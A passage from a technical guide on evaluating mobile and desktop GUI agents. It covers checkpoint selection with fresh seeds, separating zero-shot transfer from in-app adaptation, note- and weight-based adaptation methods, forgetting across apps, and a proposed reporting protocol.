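3. **Run the shortlist again with fresh seeds.** Each of the three makes 135 new attempts, nine per template. The developer chooses between them using only these new scores.
4. **Test once.** The chosen checkpoint and the starting model attempt the same instances in the five test apps, with the same step limit and checker.
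5. **Publish the whole curve.** After recording the test result, the developer scores the other checkpoints on the test apps too. The plot marks the chosen checkpoint and states the rule that picked it.

The shortlist might look like this:

| Checkpoint | First round (of 45) | Fresh seeds (of 135) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | 18 (40.0%) | 53 (39.3%) |
| Step 300 | 19 (42.2%) | 50 (37.0%) |
| Step 400 | 18 (40.0%) | 49 (36.3%) |

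Step 300 scored highest in the first round, but its score fell by 5 points with fresh seeds. Such a drop is normal for the top scorer in a noisy comparison. Step 200 now leads by three successes in 135, or 2.2 points. This lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 4 points, so the tie rule applies, and it also selects step 200. The three checkpoints may be equally good.

The fresh seeds remove the effect of luck in the first round, but the checkpoint that wins the second round still benefits slightly from luck in that round. Both rounds also use the same three apps. The validation score is therefore still slightly too high as a forecast for new apps, so the developer needs the separate test.

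If the developer doesn't want to train the final agent on only nine apps, they can use the validation result to set the length of a second run. They train on all 12 apps for 200 steps and test the last checkpoint. This would take perhaps another 50 GPU hours, judging by Gu and colleagues' longest run. However, an agent with more apps to learn from may need more steps, and the developer has no unseen apps left outside the test set to check this.

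With several training runs, the developer should apply the same checkpoint selection rule to each and report the average test score. Choosing the run with the best test score would reintroduce the selection bias.

The published curve will often show a checkpoint that did better on the test apps than the chosen one. The developer should leave the reported score as it is, since a gap of about 7 points is normal even among ten equally good checkpoints.

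## Telling zero-shot transfer from adaptation on the test apps

The tests of unseen apps described so far assume that the agent stops learning before it encounters those apps. Some developers want it to keep learning on them. For example, a company that installs an agent for its own accounting software might let it practise there overnight. The company would then care how well the agent does after a given amount of practice. A zero-shot score can't show that, because an agent that starts badly may learn fast.

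Once an agent has practised in a test app, the app is no longer unseen, so the developer has to hold out tasks within that app, preferably from templates the agent hasn't practised. The developer also must not use the app to make earlier decisions, such as how many steps the adaptation lasts.

### Eight practice tasks per app

After the agent had trained for 500 steps on the 12 seen apps, Gu and colleagues trained it for 50 more on the five test apps, with rewards from AndroidWorld's scripts. Each app had eight practice instances, which came from the same 16 templates as the test but had different details. The agent practised eight versions of one task in Clock, which has only one template, and one version of each of eight tasks in Broccoli.

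*CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 27.1% before adaptation, or 13 of the 48 test instances. A single model trained on all five apps gained 6.3 points, or 3 instances. Five separate models, one per app, gained 10.4 points, or 5 instances, which brought the total to 18.

The 13 successes are a zero-shot result. The 18 came after adaptation, when the agent had practised every template in the test, so they measure performance on unseen instances. The gain of 10.4 points therefore can't be added to the earlier 8.3 points as further evidence of transfer to unseen apps. It shows that practising a task in an app helps with new versions of that task, though the evidence is weak, because even five gains with no losses would miss the 5% significance threshold.

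Gu and colleagues credit the separate models' better result to personalised training. But each separate model apparently trained for 50 steps on a single app, while the shared model's 50 steps were spread across all five. If the batches were the same size as in the main training, each separate model made about 800 attempts in its app, while the shared model made about 160 in each. Either the extra practice or chance could explain the difference of two tasks.

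The paper also plots test success over the 50 steps without stating whether the gains come from the last checkpoint or the best one. Picking the best of five equally good checkpoints would add about 5.6 points to measured success. With a separate model for each app, a developer could pick a different step for each one. That would roughly double the bias because each choice would depend on so few attempts.

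### Written notes and weight updates in CoAdapt-GUI

CoAdapt-GUI adapts an agent by changing both its weights and a set of notes in its prompt. Each note describes when a procedure applies, its steps, common mistakes and how to check the result. One note for a calendar tells the agent to reopen a saved event and check every field.

The first notes come from the training apps. A filter rejects notes that contain app names or internal identifiers, and the agent receives only notes from apps in the same Google Play category as the new app. If no training app is in that category, the agent starts without notes.

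In each round of practice, the agent attempts a task four times with each of up to two versions of the notes. The software rates the versions by their success, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, compares successful and failed attempts and writes a revision to try in later rounds. The same attempts also train a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. The training groups attempts as in GRPO, except that each group includes only attempts at the same task with the same notes. Otherwise, the training could credit the agent's actions for a success due to better notes.

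The two kinds of update can help each other. During practice in Chrome, every attempt in the first 11 rounds failed, so the weight updates had nothing to learn from. In round 12, with revised notes, one of four attempts succeeded, for an average reward of 0.25. That success could have been luck, but it shows how notes might get training started.

The agent may see the practice tasks, the app's screens and the checker's result for each attempt. It gets no demonstrations, and the test tasks and their results stay hidden until the notes and weights are frozen.

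On AndroidWorld-Generalization, CoAdapt-GUI completed an average of 45.0% of the 48 test instances (21.6) over five runs, compared with 37.5% (18) for the separate models of Gu and colleagues. Guo and colleagues took the 37.5% from the earlier paper without rerunning that method. Their own five runs had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, but a different emulator set-up, or a lucky checkpoint in the earlier study, could still explain part of the 7.5-point lead. Their comparison with a version that adapts only the notes is more reliable because they ran both. That version completed 35.0%, about five instances fewer than the full method.

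All these scores are for new instances of practised templates. To test new templates, Guo and colleagues built AndroidWorld Plus, with 12 training apps and 13 target apps. The agent practises 60 templates in the target apps, with at most 160 attempts per app, and is tested on 105 instances of 35 other templates. The table converts the reported percentages into task counts. Some counts end in a half, presumably because they average several runs.

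| | All tasks (105) | Familiar categories (54) | New categories (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes, no adaptation | 40.5 (38.6%) | 25.5 | 15 |
| Notes from training apps, no adaptation | 45.5 (43.3%) | 30.5 | 15 |
| Only weights adapted | 42 (40.0%) | 29 | 13 |
| Only notes adapted | 50.5 (48.1%) | 34.5 | 16 |
| Notes and weights adapted | 55.5 (52.9%) | 38 | 17.5 |

The gain from 38.6% to 52.9% represents 15 more successful tasks. Five of these came from using only notes from the training apps, before the agent had practised in the target apps, so they are zero-shot transfer. The other ten came from adaptation. Only 2.5 of the 15 were in app categories absent from training, so the method has shown little benefit there.

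The agent with only its weights adapted completed 1.5 more tasks than the agent without notes. According to the paper, the adapted agent also kept the notes from the training apps, so the fairer comparison is with an agent that had only those notes, and it completed 3.5 fewer tasks than that agent. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, where practice and test tasks shared templates, weight updates added five successes on a test less than half the size. This suggests that much of what an agent learns from weight updates is specific to the tasks it practised, though the two experiments also used different models and amounts of practice.

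Some held-out templates are more like the practice templates than others. Guo and colleagues sorted each app's templates by name and used roughly the first 60% for practice, so they couldn't pick a favourable split. But in the settings app, the agent practises switching Bluetooth on and off, and most of the test is switching Wi-Fi on and off. In the calendar app, it mostly practises adding and deleting events, while the test consists entirely of questions about events. These two apps make up a third of the test.

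### Experience stored from other apps

An agent can also use stored experience in a new app without having practised there. *UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a memory of plans, short skills and past mistakes during reinforcement learning. It replaces specific details with blanks, so a plan for emailing one person can serve for another. In each group of training attempts, some receive the full guidance, some only the plan and some nothing, which pushes the agent to learn the skills instead of depending on the memory.

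They then tested the agent in five apps absent from its training: Bluecoins, Cantook, Maps.me, Pi Music and Zoom. Without the memory, the trained agent matched or beat the starting model in all five. With it, the agent did better still, especially in Bluecoins and Maps.me. The memory came only from the training apps, so both sets of results are zero-shot, even though the agent consults it during the test. If the agent had stored its attempts in Zoom and used them in later Zoom tasks, that would have been adaptation.

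The benefit of the memory looks small across all 138 tasks in AndroidLab's nine apps. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 48 tasks, the trained agent 60, and the trained agent with memory 62. Even one extra success in each of the five held-out apps would add five tasks, more than the overall gain of two. Unless the held-out and full-benchmark results come from different runs, the agent probably completed fewer tasks in the other four apps with memory than without it.

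### Forgetting earlier apps

Training in a new app can damage skills the agent already had. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report retesting the training apps after adaptation, so their gains could come with losses in those apps. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, did retest other apps. In their method, the agent explores a desktop app, GPT-5 writes practice tasks suited to the agent's current ability, and an AI judge supplies the rewards. The judge's verdicts matched human ones on 93.7% of 288 attempts. The test uses existing benchmark tasks.

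They adapted UI-TARS-1.5-7B to LibreOffice's presentation app Impress, then to the maths program KAlgebra and finally to the spreadsheet app Calc. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three evaluation runs:

| App (test tasks) | Start | After Impress | After KAlgebra | After Calc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (107) | 31.1 | 40.7 | 36.7 | 33.9 |
| KAlgebra (31) | 10.8 | 12.9 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
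| Calc (107) | 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Writer (83) | 15.7 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Thunderbird (15) | 35.5 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| Celestia (33) | 17.2 | 23.2 | 20.2 | 24.2 |
| Average of the six apps | 19.5 | 23.9 | 25.1 | 25.9 |

The agent gained about ten tasks in Impress and then lost seven of them while adapting to the other two apps, although its average score rose at every stage. Xue and colleagues conclude that the agent adapts without catastrophic forgetting, but comparing its final 33.9% in Impress with the original 31.1% hides the loss. The final score should be compared with the 40.7% the agent had reached before it moved on to the other apps.

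By the end, the agent had improved more in the apps it never practised. It completed about 11 more of the 131 tasks in Writer, Thunderbird and Celestia, and about five more of the 245 in the three apps it had adapted to. Most of the lasting benefit in this sequence was therefore zero-shot transfer, even though the method is designed for adaptation. The six-app average somewhat exaggerates the benefit because Thunderbird, with only 15 tasks, makes up a sixth of that average.

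Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, forgot much less. Its score in Impress rose from 27.0% to 39.2% and was still 37.3% after it adapted to four more apps. Results for single clicks are mixed too. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, trained models on phone, desktop and web screens in turn. Over the sequence, accuracy on phone icons fell from 76.4% to 70.7% for GUI-Actor but rose from 59.8% to 65.5% for SeeClick, both trained by imitation. Developers therefore have to measure forgetting for each agent.

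One way to avoid the problem is to keep a separate adapter for each app and leave the original model unchanged. The phone would then load the Broccoli adapter only in Broccoli. This doesn't settle how to handle tasks that use several apps, since nobody trained the adapters to work together.

### A protocol for testing adaptation

A developer who wants to measure adaptation could follow these rules:

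1. State what the agent may do in the new app. This includes the number of attempts, who writes the practice tasks and where the rewards come from. The amounts of practice vary enormously, from at most 160 attempts per app in AndroidWorld Plus to about 28,800 in the experiments by Xue and colleagues (225 steps of 128 attempts). A new app usually comes without a checker, and practice on a real phone could send real messages, so a result that depends on scripts and a resettable emulator should say so.
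2. Hold out templates within each app, and look for near-copies among the practice tasks. AndroidWorld-Generalization is poorly suited to this, because Clock and Audio Recorder have one template each. Halving the templates of the other three apps would leave seven for the test. A benchmark with ten templates per app, like AnyAppBench, could use six for practice and four for the test.
3. Give every baseline the same budget, and report the attempts each one actually made. A method with one fixed set of notes may use only half of a limit meant for two. If a stronger model writes the notes, another baseline should receive notes that this model wrote without seeing any attempts. The developer should also adapt the original starting model in the same way, to find out whether training on other apps made the agent learn faster.
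4. Choose the number of adaptation steps on validation apps, and use the same number for every test app.
5. Retest the earlier apps after each adaptation, and compare each score with the one from just before it. If the agent adapts to several apps in turn, repeat the retest at the end.
6. Report the zero-shot score beside the adapted one, on the same held-out tasks. A plot of success against the number of attempts in the new app shows both, since its first point, at zero attempts, is the zero-shot score.
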